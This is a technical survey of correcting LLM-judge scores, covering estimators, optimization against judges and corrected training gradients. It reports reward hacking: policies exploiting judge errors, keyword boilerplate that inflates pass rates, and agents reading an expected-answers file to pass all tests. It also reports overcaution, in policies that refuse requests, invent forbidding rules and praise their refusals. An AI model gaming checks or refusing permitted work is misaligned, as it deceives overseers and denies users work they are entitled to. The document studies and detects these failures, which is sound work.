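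An analyst with that many labels does not need the old correction. A random sample of 200 outputs from the new policy gives a valid difference estimate with a standard error of about 0.031, the same as in the original study. Adding the audit's mean residual to the reused estimate is equivalent, because the audit sample then serves as the new calibration set. Landesberg and Narayan mention this repair but prefer to fit a new correction, because adding a constant fixes only the mean.

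Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, reach a similar conclusion about moving a judge between tasks. They studied 13 judges, most of them small, that state the probability that an answer is correct. Adjusting those probabilities on one task and reusing the adjustment on another did harm in 34% of cases. Refitting the adjustment on 16 labels from the new task cut this to 9%. A formal test for rejecting bad adjustments was valid, but it caught only 13% of failures even with 1,024 labels. An adjustment that the test doesn't reject may therefore still fail.

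### Errors that cancel in the mean

The audit tests only the average error, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the corrected scores are 0.15 too high on the new model's legal answers and 0.15 too low on its medical answers, with equal numbers of each. The mean residual is zero, so the estimated average for the whole pool is right. But a hospital using the medical scores would underrate the model, and a law firm using the legal scores would overrate it. The overall average would also be wrong if the mix of questions later changed.

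Afrin and Shihab state the general point as an inequality. If $q$ is the corrected score and $\eta(q)$ is the true acceptance rate among outputs with that score, then

$$E\,|\eta(q) - q| \;\ge\; |E[Y] - E[q]|.$$

The right side is the size of the mean residual. If it is large, the scores must be wrong somewhere, but the left side can be large even when the right side is zero.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the audit sample into tenths by judge score and checking the residuals in each. This finds some canceling errors, but 200 labels leave only 20 in each tenth, where the smallest detectable shift is about 0.27. With a small audit, it is better to choose two or three groups that matter for the decision, such as the legal and medical answers, and label enough outputs in each.

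A judge's errors can also cancel when two models are compared. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large badly overrated both of Fiedler's models, but by nearly the same amount, so the raw difference of +0.025 almost matched the true difference of +0.026. With the other judge, the errors did not cancel, and the raw difference was −0.040.

### Comparing many models

Public leaderboards compare dozens of models, and their rankings can be very uncertain even when they are based on human votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

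Their method corrects the judge separately for each pair of models. Each pair has its own human votes and its own PPI++ weight, so the method can rely on the judge for pairs the judge predicts well and nearly ignore it for the rest. The platform can also use earlier votes to choose which pair to show next, provided it records the probability of each choice and weights each vote by the inverse of that probability. In synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

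With a better judge, the platform can use less of its human feedback on randomly chosen pairs. But Sargent and colleagues prove that unless the judge is perfect, this random share can't shrink to zero without making the inference unreliable. So a platform running a leaderboard can't label a few early models thoroughly and then leave later ones entirely to the judge.

### Reweighting old outputs

Reweighting avoids new labels by treating old outputs as if the new policy had written them. The weight of an old response is the probability that the new policy would produce it, divided by the probability that the old one would. A language model writes one token at a time, so this weight is a product over the whole response:

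$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{token}_t)}.$$

Small differences compound over many tokens. If the two log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.03 per token, the weight after 300 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 8,000. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the raw weights for the larger Llama model spanned 130 orders of magnitude.

Smoothing these weights produced a high effective sample size but ranked the policies no better than chance. When the effective sample size is close to the full total, the weights are nearly equal, so the reweighted estimate is close to the old policy's average, whichever new policy is being evaluated. In removing the extreme weights, smoothing also removed most of the information about how the policies differ.

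The raw weights were unreliable. The clone uses the same model and instructions as the base, so every weight should be 1. Its effective sample size before smoothing was 26%, which means the service's reported probabilities contained substantial error.

More accurate probabilities wouldn't fix reweighting for long responses. Landesberg and Narayan identified the kind of response that makes up 90% of each new policy's output. For the three policies that really differed from the base, only 19% to 49% of the old responses were of that kind. They then simulated sequences whose probabilities were known exactly. When the policies differed moderately or strongly, the share of old sequences typical of the new policy fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the error of the reweighted estimate grew 20- to 50-fold. Scoring fresh outputs from the new policy kept the error near 0.01 at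 every length.

Fresh outputs are also cheap to generate and score, so reweighting is worth considering mainly when the new policy is no longer available or barely differs from the old one, or when responses are very short, such as a choice among a few tools.

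## Evaluating a model optimized against the judge

Developers often choose or train a policy to score well with the judge. The old correction is then wrong in a predictable direction, even if the judge and the prompts stay the same.

The residual is the expert label minus the judge score. Selecting for high scores favors outputs that experts would accept, but it also favors outputs that the judge overrates, which have negative residuals, and discards outputs that it wrongly rejects, which have positive residuals. With an imperfect yes-or-no judge, selection therefore lowers the mean residual.

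### The simplest case

Suppose the developer in the running example keeps only the outputs that the judge accepts. Of the 10,000 outputs, 6,000 remain, and 4,500 of those are good, so the true rate rises from 0.50 to 0.75. But the judge's acceptance rate is now 1.00, and the old correction subtracts only 0.10, for an estimate of 0.90. Rogan-Gladen gives (1.00 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 1.17, which is impossible for a rate.

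Fresh expert labels on a random sample of the kept outputs fix this. In a sample of 200, experts typically reject 50, so the mean residual is −0.25 and the estimate is 0.75. Its standard error is 0.031, the same as the 200 labels would give without a judge, because the judge gives every output the same score and so no longer reduces the number of labels needed.

Now suppose the developer trains the policy further. The judge still accepts everything, but experts would accept only 40% of the new outputs.

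| | Original pool | Only accepted outputs kept | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean residual | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.60 |
| Difference estimator, old labels | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PPI++, old labels | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rogan-Gladen, old labels | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Difference estimator, fresh labels | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

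The old correction gives 0.90 whatever the true rate is, because it depends only on the judge's acceptance rate, which can't rise any further. PPI++ gives the correct rate in the middle column because filtering by verdict doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are good. Training does change that share, so PPI++ then fails too.

### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n candidate answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest judge score. With a yes-or-no judge, the developer keeps an accepted candidate if there is one and a rejected candidate otherwise. The effect depends on how good answers are spread across prompts. The table compares two pools of candidates. In the first, half of the candidates for every prompt are good. In the second, half of the prompts get only good candidates and the other half get only bad ones. The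 table assumes that the judge errs independently on each candidate.

| Candidates per prompt | True rate, half good on every prompt | Old correction | True rate, all good or all bad | Old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If all the candidates for a prompt are equally good or bad, choosing among them can't improve the true rate, so any rise in the judge's acceptance rate is error.

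Real tasks can come close to this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and select the one it rated best. The share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 0.27 with one candidate to 0.29 with 16, but the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that share grew from 0.20 to 0.59. With 16 candidates, a correction learned on single candidates would have put the pass rate at about 0.68.

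A judge's overall agreement with experts is a poor guide to how well it picks the best answer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The two sets of scores agreed mostly on which prompts got good answers. Choosing by judge score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought, partly because the judge gave about two thirds of the compared answers identical scores. When the judge compared pairs of answers directly, the share rose from 21% to 61%, though choosing between two answers is an easier task.

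### Prompt optimization

A developer can also rewrite the policy's instructions, keep the version with the highest average judge score and repeat. Chance alone makes the winner look too good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement when the best of $K$ candidates wins on a fresh test set as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured gains, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten versions, a spread of 0.04 and an $h^2$ of one half, the winner's gain looks about 0.03 too large.

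Scoring the winner on new cases removes this kind of error, but not a systematic error in the judge, which a rewritten prompt can exploit on every case. Wahi describes such a failure in a system that reviews contracts for compliance. The judge checked whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers, but gave too much weight to certain keywords. An optimizer model rewrote the system's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. A correction learned beforehand would have subtracted the same amount from both figures and left the 57-point gain unchanged.

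Wahi's system also withholds some cases from the optimizer and warns if the pass rate improves only on the training cases. This is a sensible check for memorization, but it would probably miss the keyword trick, which works on any case the same judge scores.

### Reinforcement learning

Filtering and best-of-n can only choose among outputs that the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself over hundreds of steps, so it can make a rare kind of output common. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and training makes those with above-average judge scores more likely. Answers that the judge accepts by mistake get the same reward as those it accepts correctly.

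The share of rewards that goes to bad answers depends on how hard the prompts are. With the example's judge, if half of all answers are good, a quarter of the accepted answers are bad. If only 5% are good, the judge correctly accepts 4.5% of all answers and wrongly accepts 28.5%, so 86% of the rewards go to bad answers.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) taught a small model several kinds of empty or meaningless answer that some judges accept, then trained it on mathematics problems with a judge as the only reward. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. It first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Without the initial teaching, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

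Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, without planting any flaws. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards, in 12 pairings of judge and trained model. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Wang used correct answers only to measure accuracy on 200 other problems. The table shows five of the pairings. Its last column gives the acceptance rate after 150 training steps, adjusted with a correction learned before training.

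| Judge | Policy | Judge's acceptance rate | True accuracy | Old correction reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.61 | 0.73 |

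In the first row, an analyst using the old labels would report that accuracy had more than doubled, when the policy had lost almost all of its ability. Even with the best judge, the old correction overestimates accuracy by 0.11 or 0.12. Average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 for any combination. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 0.054, so the judge had been limiting its improvement. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve under either reward.

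This differs from the pattern Gao and colleagues described in 2023, in which optimizing against a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) first improved true quality and then reduced it. In Wang's experiments, the policy could exploit the judges' errors from the first step.

Wang also asked what predicts how badly training fools a judge. The judge's AUC before training, which is the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, predicted the eventual damage better than the gap in ability between judge and policy did (rank correlations of −0.69 and −0.30). With only 12 combinations, the difference between the two correlations could still be chance. Another result also counts against the theory that the gap matters most. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, but training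 fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

Another measure, based on how steeply correctness rises with the judge's raw score, had looked even better on the first eight combinations. But when Wang fixed its predictions in advance and tested them on three new judges, it did no better than AUC. A judge's size isn't a reliable guide either. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters came to accept about 37% (Qwen2.5), 67% (Llama) and 85% (OLMo-2) of the wrong answers they would initially have rejected.

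### When the gold standard is also a model

Unlike GSM8K, most tasks that developers need a judge for have no answer key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied general instructions and used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard". The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used these models as judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

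Policies trained with judges that scored immediately usually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. Using larger judges only delayed the decline. Other judges were trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Policies trained with them scored well with both their own judge and the gold-standard judge.

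A judge's agreement with the gold standard before policy training didn't predict whether policies trained against it would exploit it. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters and access to written grading criteria reached an agreement of 0.897, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 0.893, but policies trained against it still exploited it.

The apparent success of the reasoning judges was a different failure. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the successful policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B. In all of them, the policy refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it and praised its own refusal. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this strategy didn't stop it.

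An analyst who used gpt-oss-120b's scores as expert labels would have found small residuals here and concluded that the correction was sound. For an optimized policy, at least some of the labels, including those for a transport audit, have to come from people or a mechanical check.

### A reward that stayed calibrated

Training against a judge doesn't always go wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on competition mathematics. Their judge, which the company FuturixAI built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and never gave it the answer key.

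Over 100 training steps, the judge scored 25,600 of the policy's own answers, and its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. The mean residual hardly changed, so an old correction would have remained accurate to within about 0.02. The policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a separate test, almost the same result as with rewards from the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards produced no clear gain. This is good evidence that a fixed judge can remain usable through a training run, though it comes from a single run on one kind of task.

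Calibration is one possible explanation. If 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are good, and every other score likewise matches the share of good outputs, then choosing outputs by score alone leaves the mean residual at zero. In the running example, an accepted output would count as 0.75 instead of 1, and keeping only accepted outputs would correctly give 0.75. But calibration doesn't protect against every kind of optimization. In the best-of-16 case where each prompt's candidates are all good or all bad, the calibrated score would still be 0.75 when the true rate is 0.50. Training can also produce new kinds of bad output that receive high scores.

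Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison suggests that calibration wasn't the main reason. They also trained a policy using the same 27-billion-parameter model, but with scores taken in the ordinary way from its next-token probabilities. These scores were less accurate, at 0.09 to 0.13 too low, but they didn't become inflated either.

| Experiment | Judge | Policy | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
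| Wang | 0.6B to 8B | 0.5B and 1.5B | 150 to 250 steps | Acceptance rose, accuracy flat or lower |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.7B to 14B | 4B to 8B | Up to 1,200 steps | Policies exploited the judges |
| Zhou, self-training | 4B, judging itself | 4B | Two rounds | Acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.94, accuracy flat at about 0.20 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | 27B | 1.7B | 100 steps | Scores stayed close to the truth |

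The most plausible explanation is the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On the policy's answers during training, the AUC was 0.956 for the calibrated judge and 0.943 for the ordinary reading, whereas Wang's judges started between 0.68 and 0.89. A weak judge may not offer comparable protection even when it is given the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the true answer to each GSM8K problem, but its scores still rose sharply while the policy's accuracy peaked early.

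Score inflation also depends on task difficulty. Zhou notes that a judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true rate by at most 1 minus the true rate, so inflation is necessarily small when the policy is usually right. In Zhou's self-training runs, the gap reached 0.74 when the policy answered without written reasoning and was right about 20% of the time, compared with 0.09 when it could reason and started out right 84% of the time.

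But difficulty alone doesn't explain the stable result. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy on problems it mostly failed. The judge's average score there was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. Yet the judge accepted a steady 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout training. It was overconfident because the problems were harder, not because the policy had learned to exploit it. The correction fails in either case. An analyst who added the +0.05 or so from the full problem set would report 0.33, almost twice the true rate.

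A judge that doesn't fail in one training run of 100 steps may still fail in a longer run, or even in a repeat of the same one. A run of 100 steps is long enough for some judges to fail, since most of Wang's began to fail clearly within 50. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the trick that fooled the gold-standard judge began to spread rapidly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Repeated runs can also differ by chance. When Zhou repeated the self-training with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate became inflated in three of five runs.

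### Warning signs

The clearest sign is a judge score that rises while fresh expert verdicts do not improve. To look for it, the analyst has experts label random outputs from the start and from later in training, then checks whether the mean residual has fallen. Suppose it falls from −0.10 to −0.25, as in the simplest case. With 100 labels from each end of the run, a standard test detects the change about two thirds of the time. Spreading the same 200 labels over five evenly spaced checkpoints and fitting a straight line detects it only about 40% of the time, though it gives some idea of when the change happened. Larger failures need far fewer labels. For a shift like the one in Wang's second row, from −0.24 to −0.66, 30 labels at each end would usually be enough. (Developers can also use fresh labels during training, through label schedules and corrected gradients.)

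The labels should come from the prompts the study is about. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with judges supplying the reward. On the training questions, each judge rewarded wrong answers from the model trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the models had mostly memorized individual wrong answers. Labels from the training questions would have greatly overstated the difference on new questions.

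Repeated phrasing is easy to spot. Reading a few dozen outputs would have exposed both Wahi's keyword boilerplate and the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But finding no such pattern is only weak evidence that the judge's scores are valid. In Wang's experiments, the wrong answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a bad plan or an arithmetic mistake. One had every step right except that it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. These answers were usually shorter than the wrong answers the judge caught, so a check for padding would have missed them.

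Near-perfect scores are suspicious in themselves. Wahi plants "canary" cases that a system can't pass without cheating, so that a score of 100% triggers an investigation. The idea arose by accident, when some agents found a file with the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test, including one whose expected answer made no sense. Without access to the file, the same system passed 68%.

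Averages can also hide what a policy has stopped doing. One of Yue and Vance's judges rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. A Llama model trained with it then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. It could still answer them, and got 94% right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked no different from those of models trained with equally strict but random rejections, so the loss was visible only when results were compared by type of question.

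### What a second judge can catch

A cheaper check is to have another judge score the optimized outputs. If its scores fall as the first judge's rise, something is wrong. If both sets of scores rise, the outputs may be better, or the judges may share the same weakness.

Judges often share weaknesses. On Zhou's programming problems, three judges from two model families all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as they would if their errors were independent. In the mathematics experiment, Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three families agreed. This panel still accepted 44% of wrong answers before self-training and 65% afterward, although the policy had trained only against its own verdicts. When all three judges were used as the reward, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose more, from 41% to 73%, and a fourth, larger judge not used in training also became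 easier to fool. Judges can also be too strict on the same answers. When one of Yue and Vance's four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

A second judge sometimes helps. Wang found that answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, but answers that had fooled stronger Qwen2.5 judges partly fooled it too. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful warning, but their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right.

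Changing how the judge works can be more effective than adding another judge. Zhou's mathematics judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when told to recalculate the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before assessing the policy's, it accepted only 1%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems but had been following the solution in front of it. The method works less well when the judge can't solve the task. On the programming problems, it reduced the best-of-16 gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also needs an answer that the judge can compare with its own, which essays and legal advice don't provide. For such tasks, the analyst still needs experts to label new outputs from the optimized policy.

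## Training on corrected judge scores

Fresh expert labels show how good an optimized policy is, but only after training has rewarded the judge's mistakes, so a developer might want to correct the scores during training. Subtracting the judge's average error can correct a reported average score, but it doesn't help training, which depends on the differences between scores, because the subtraction leaves those differences unchanged.

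### Why a mean correction leaves the incentive in place

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters $\phi$ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Let $u$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a response, which is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely. As *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out, the expected update is the average of score times direction, $E[f\,u]$. Adding a constant $c$ to every score gives

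$$E[(f+c)\,u] = E[f\,u] + c\,E[u] = E[f\,u].$$

The last term vanishes because the directions average to zero. A policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely.

The constant can even differ between prompts, as long as it doesn't depend on the response. GRPO relies on this when it subtracts each group's average score to reduce noise. According to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), subtracting anything whose expected effect isn't zero biases the update. A judge that scores every legal answer 0.2 too high therefore distorts a reported average but doesn't harm training. Errors harm training only when they differ between responses to the same prompt.

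In the running example, suppose 500 of the 5,000 bad outputs use a trick, such as citing a source that doesn't exist, and the judge accepts all 500. It accepts 1,000 of the other 4,500 bad outputs, so its specificity is still 0.70.

| Kind of output | Expert label | Average judge score | After subtracting 0.10 | After Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Bad, with the trick | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
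| Other bad | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.13 |

Both corrections bring the overall average to the true 0.50, and both leave the trick with the highest score.

If the judge had the same error rates on every kind of output, the expected update would be J times the correct one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that training then improves the policy if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and makes the policy worse if J is negative. The judge in the example has a J of 0.60 overall, but if every bad output used the trick, J would be 0.90 − 1.00, or −0.10.

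In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to each reward during training. They estimate a reward model's error rates once, on about 1,500 held-out mathematics examples, after corrupting half the correct answers. A small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.5% to 59.2%, and three other combinations of policy and reward model gained 2 to 5 points.

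These gains probably did not come from removing errors. In the variant of GRPO used here, the formula multiplies every reward difference by the same number, about 1.7 or 2.2, so giving the reward more weight should have a similar effect. With artificial noise, the corrected Llama model even did better than one trained on noise-free rewards (71.0% vs. 65.7%). Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels the formula entirely. Accuracy with one reward model was still 3.7 points lower with the formula than without it, so differences of a few points may be chance.

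### The corrected gradient

To correct the update itself, the developer multiplies each residual by the direction of its own response. The true rate $\theta$ changes with the policy's parameters according to

$$\nabla_\phi\,\theta = E[Y u] = E[f u] + E[(Y-f)\,u],$$

and the matching estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all responses}} f_i\,u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled responses}} (Y_i - f_i)\,u_i.$$

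This is the difference estimator with each term multiplied by a direction. The first sum uses the judge's scores on many responses, and the second uses expert scores on a few.

Suppose one parameter, the log-odds of using the trick, controls how often the policy uses it. The gradient is the share of outputs that use the trick, times the share that don't, times the average score with the trick minus the average score without it. With the judge's scores, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.00 − 0.58), or +0.020, so training makes the trick more common. With the experts' labels, it is 0.05 × 0.95 × (0 − 0.53), or −0.025. The residual term averages −0.045, exactly the difference between the two gradients, so the corrected update discourages the trick.

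The estimate is unbiased if the labeled responses are a random sample of the current policy's responses. If they had unequal chances of being labeled, the developer has to weight each one by the inverse of its chance. If they came from an older policy, the developer also has to multiply each one's weight by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, and this ratio is unreliable for long responses. The developer also can't have tuned the judge on the same labels.

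Updates are noisy when they use few labels. With eight labels per update, about two thirds of updates contain no labeled response with the trick, and these typically still reward it. The rest penalize it heavily. The correction is right on average, but the residual term has a standard error of 0.074, larger than the 0.045 correction it is meant to supply. With 200 labels per update, the standard error is 0.015. A low learning rate lets these errors average out over many updates, as long as the policy changes little in the meantime.

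### ABC-Align: accepting some bias to reduce noise

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by correcting only part of the judge's bias. It combines three average gradients: $g_Y$ from the expert labels, $g_f$ from the judge's labels on the same examples, and $G_f$ from the judge's labels on a much larger set.

$$\hat g = g_f + a\,(g_Y - g_f) + b\,(G_f - g_f)$$

The estimate's bias is $(1-a)B$, where $B$ is the difference between the judge's expected gradient and the true one, and $b$ affects only the noise. When $a = 1$, the estimate is unbiased and $b$ acts as the PPI++ weight. When $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the estimate uses only the judge's labels on the larger set.

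Unbiased versions have a limit that more judge labels can't overcome. Their variance is at least $S/n$, where $S$ is the part of the variance in the expert-label gradients that the judge's gradients don't account for. When the larger set is very large, the value of $a$ that minimizes the expected squared error is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

The method therefore applies almost the full correction when the judge's bias is large, and relies more on the judge when labels are few and noisy. Because $B$ and $S$ are unknown, Frankel and colleagues estimate what they need during training, mainly by comparing two halves of each labeled batch.

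Minimizing the total error doesn't guarantee that training discourages an exploit. A single $a$ applies to all of the model's parameters, so noise in unrelated parameters can lower $a$. If $S/n$ is four times $B^2$, then $a$ is 0.2 and 80% of the judge's bias remains. The average update on the exploit is then −0.025 + 0.8 × 0.045, or +0.011, so the policy learns to use the exploit more.

Frankel and colleagues compared ABC-Align with three alternatives: training on expert labels alone, pooling expert and judge labels as if they were equally good, and PP-SSL, an earlier method that keeps $a$ at 1. They used a synthetic task with 50 expert labels and 5,000 judge labels. When the judge was accurate, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the judge's labels alone, and its accuracy declined gradually as the judge's bias grew.

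They then trained reward models and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table shows the share of preference comparisons each trained model got right.

| Task | Expert labels alone | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model tested on RewardBench, 5% expert labels | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
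| Reward model, 5% expert labels, judge agrees with people 82% of the time | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Reward model, 5% expert labels, judge at chance (50%) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DPO, 5% expert labels | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 30% expert labels | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

In the hardest reward-model setting, with 1% expert labels and a judge that was wrong 20% of the time, ABC-Align reached 0.77, compared with 0.70 for PP-SSL and 0.64 for the expert labels alone.

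These results are good evidence that ABC-Align makes better use of scarce labels, but weak evidence that it prevents exploitation. In most of the runs, including the first row and both DPO rows, the "judge" was simulated by taking the true labels with some flipped at random, so its errors followed no pattern that a policy could learn. The five-point gain over the expert labels alone in the row with a judge at chance is also puzzling, because that judge contains no information about human preferences. The gain must come from something else, possibly random variation between runs.

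The proofs assume a fresh random batch of expert labels at every step. The reward-model and DPO experiments used one fixed labeled set, drawn from existing datasets rather than from the policy being trained. They didn't test what happens as the policy's outputs become less like the labeled examples.

The GRPO experiment did use fresh labels. At each step, Llama-3.2-3B wrote eight new responses to each grade-school math problem. A noisy reward model scored every response, and for a labeled share of the problems, an automatic check against the known answer scored the responses too. Accuracy was 72.1% with 5% of problems labeled and 75.2% with 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points above PP-SSL.

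That experiment met the conditions for an unbiased correction, since both sets of problems came from the same source and the current policy wrote every response. However, $a$ and $b$ were chosen from the same batch used for the update, so the exact error formula doesn't apply. Frankel and colleagues note that using the previous batch's values would fix this.

Unlike an automatic check, experts can't label new responses at every step at little cost. With 256 responses per step, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's training runs, labeling 5% of them for 500 steps would take 6,400 expert verdicts. GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, so the experts would have to label whole groups rather than scattered responses. A variant of ABC-Align keeps a running average of the judge's gradient bias, using labels from many recent steps, but its convergence proof requires the policy to change slowly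 relative to that average.

### How often to renew the labels

A developer with human experts will more likely label a batch, use it for a while and then replace it. Suppose the mean residual moves by 0.002 per training step and the developer tolerates a shift of 0.05. The developer then needs to replace the batch every 25 steps. A run of 500 steps needs 20 batches, including the first, which is 4,000 labels at 200 per batch.

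The tolerance covers only the drift, but each batch also has sampling error. The best use of 4,000 labels depends on both. The table assumes the residual variance stays at 0.19.

| Renewal | Labels per batch | Drift just before renewal | Standard error | Combined typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 steps | 400 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| Every 25 steps | 200 | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Every 10 steps | 80 | 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
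| Every 5 steps | 40 | 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.07 |

The schedule keeps the reported average roughly right, but this is not enough to protect training. If the trick spreads from 5% to 10% of outputs, the mean residual moves only from −0.10 to about −0.15, so an exploit can double in frequency without exceeding the tolerance. The developer also needs to check the residuals by type of output.

Drift is also unlikely to be steady. A rare trick earns few rewards at first, then spreads faster as the policy produces it more often. Suppose its share starts at 0.1% and doubles every 25 steps. After 200 steps it is about 26%, and the mean residual has moved by 0.24, an average of 0.0012 per step. That average is below the 0.002 the schedule allows for, but half of the movement comes in the last 25 steps, when the residual drifts by 0.12, or about 0.005 per step. In other runs, such as Agnihotri and Kapoor's,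 the mean residual barely moves, and the scheduled batches would show almost no change.

The judge's own scores cost almost nothing, so they can help a developer decide when to order new labels. If the true rate hasn't fallen, the mean residual can't have dropped by more than the judge's acceptance rate has risen. The developer could therefore order labels as soon as the judge's acceptance rate has risen by 0.05, without waiting for the scheduled date. The scheduled batches are still necessary because this trigger misses a policy that gets worse while its judge scores stay the same.

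### What to do at each renewal

New labels tell the developer how far the judge's errors have moved, and there are four main ways to respond.

| Response | Expert labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label new outputs and correct the gradient | A new batch each time | Noisy, especially for rare exploits |
| Update the judge | Some for tuning, others for the correction | The policy may exploit the new judge's errors |
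| Limit the policy's movement | None for the limit itself | Also limits real improvement |
| Stop training | Enough to compare checkpoints | Gives up any later gains |

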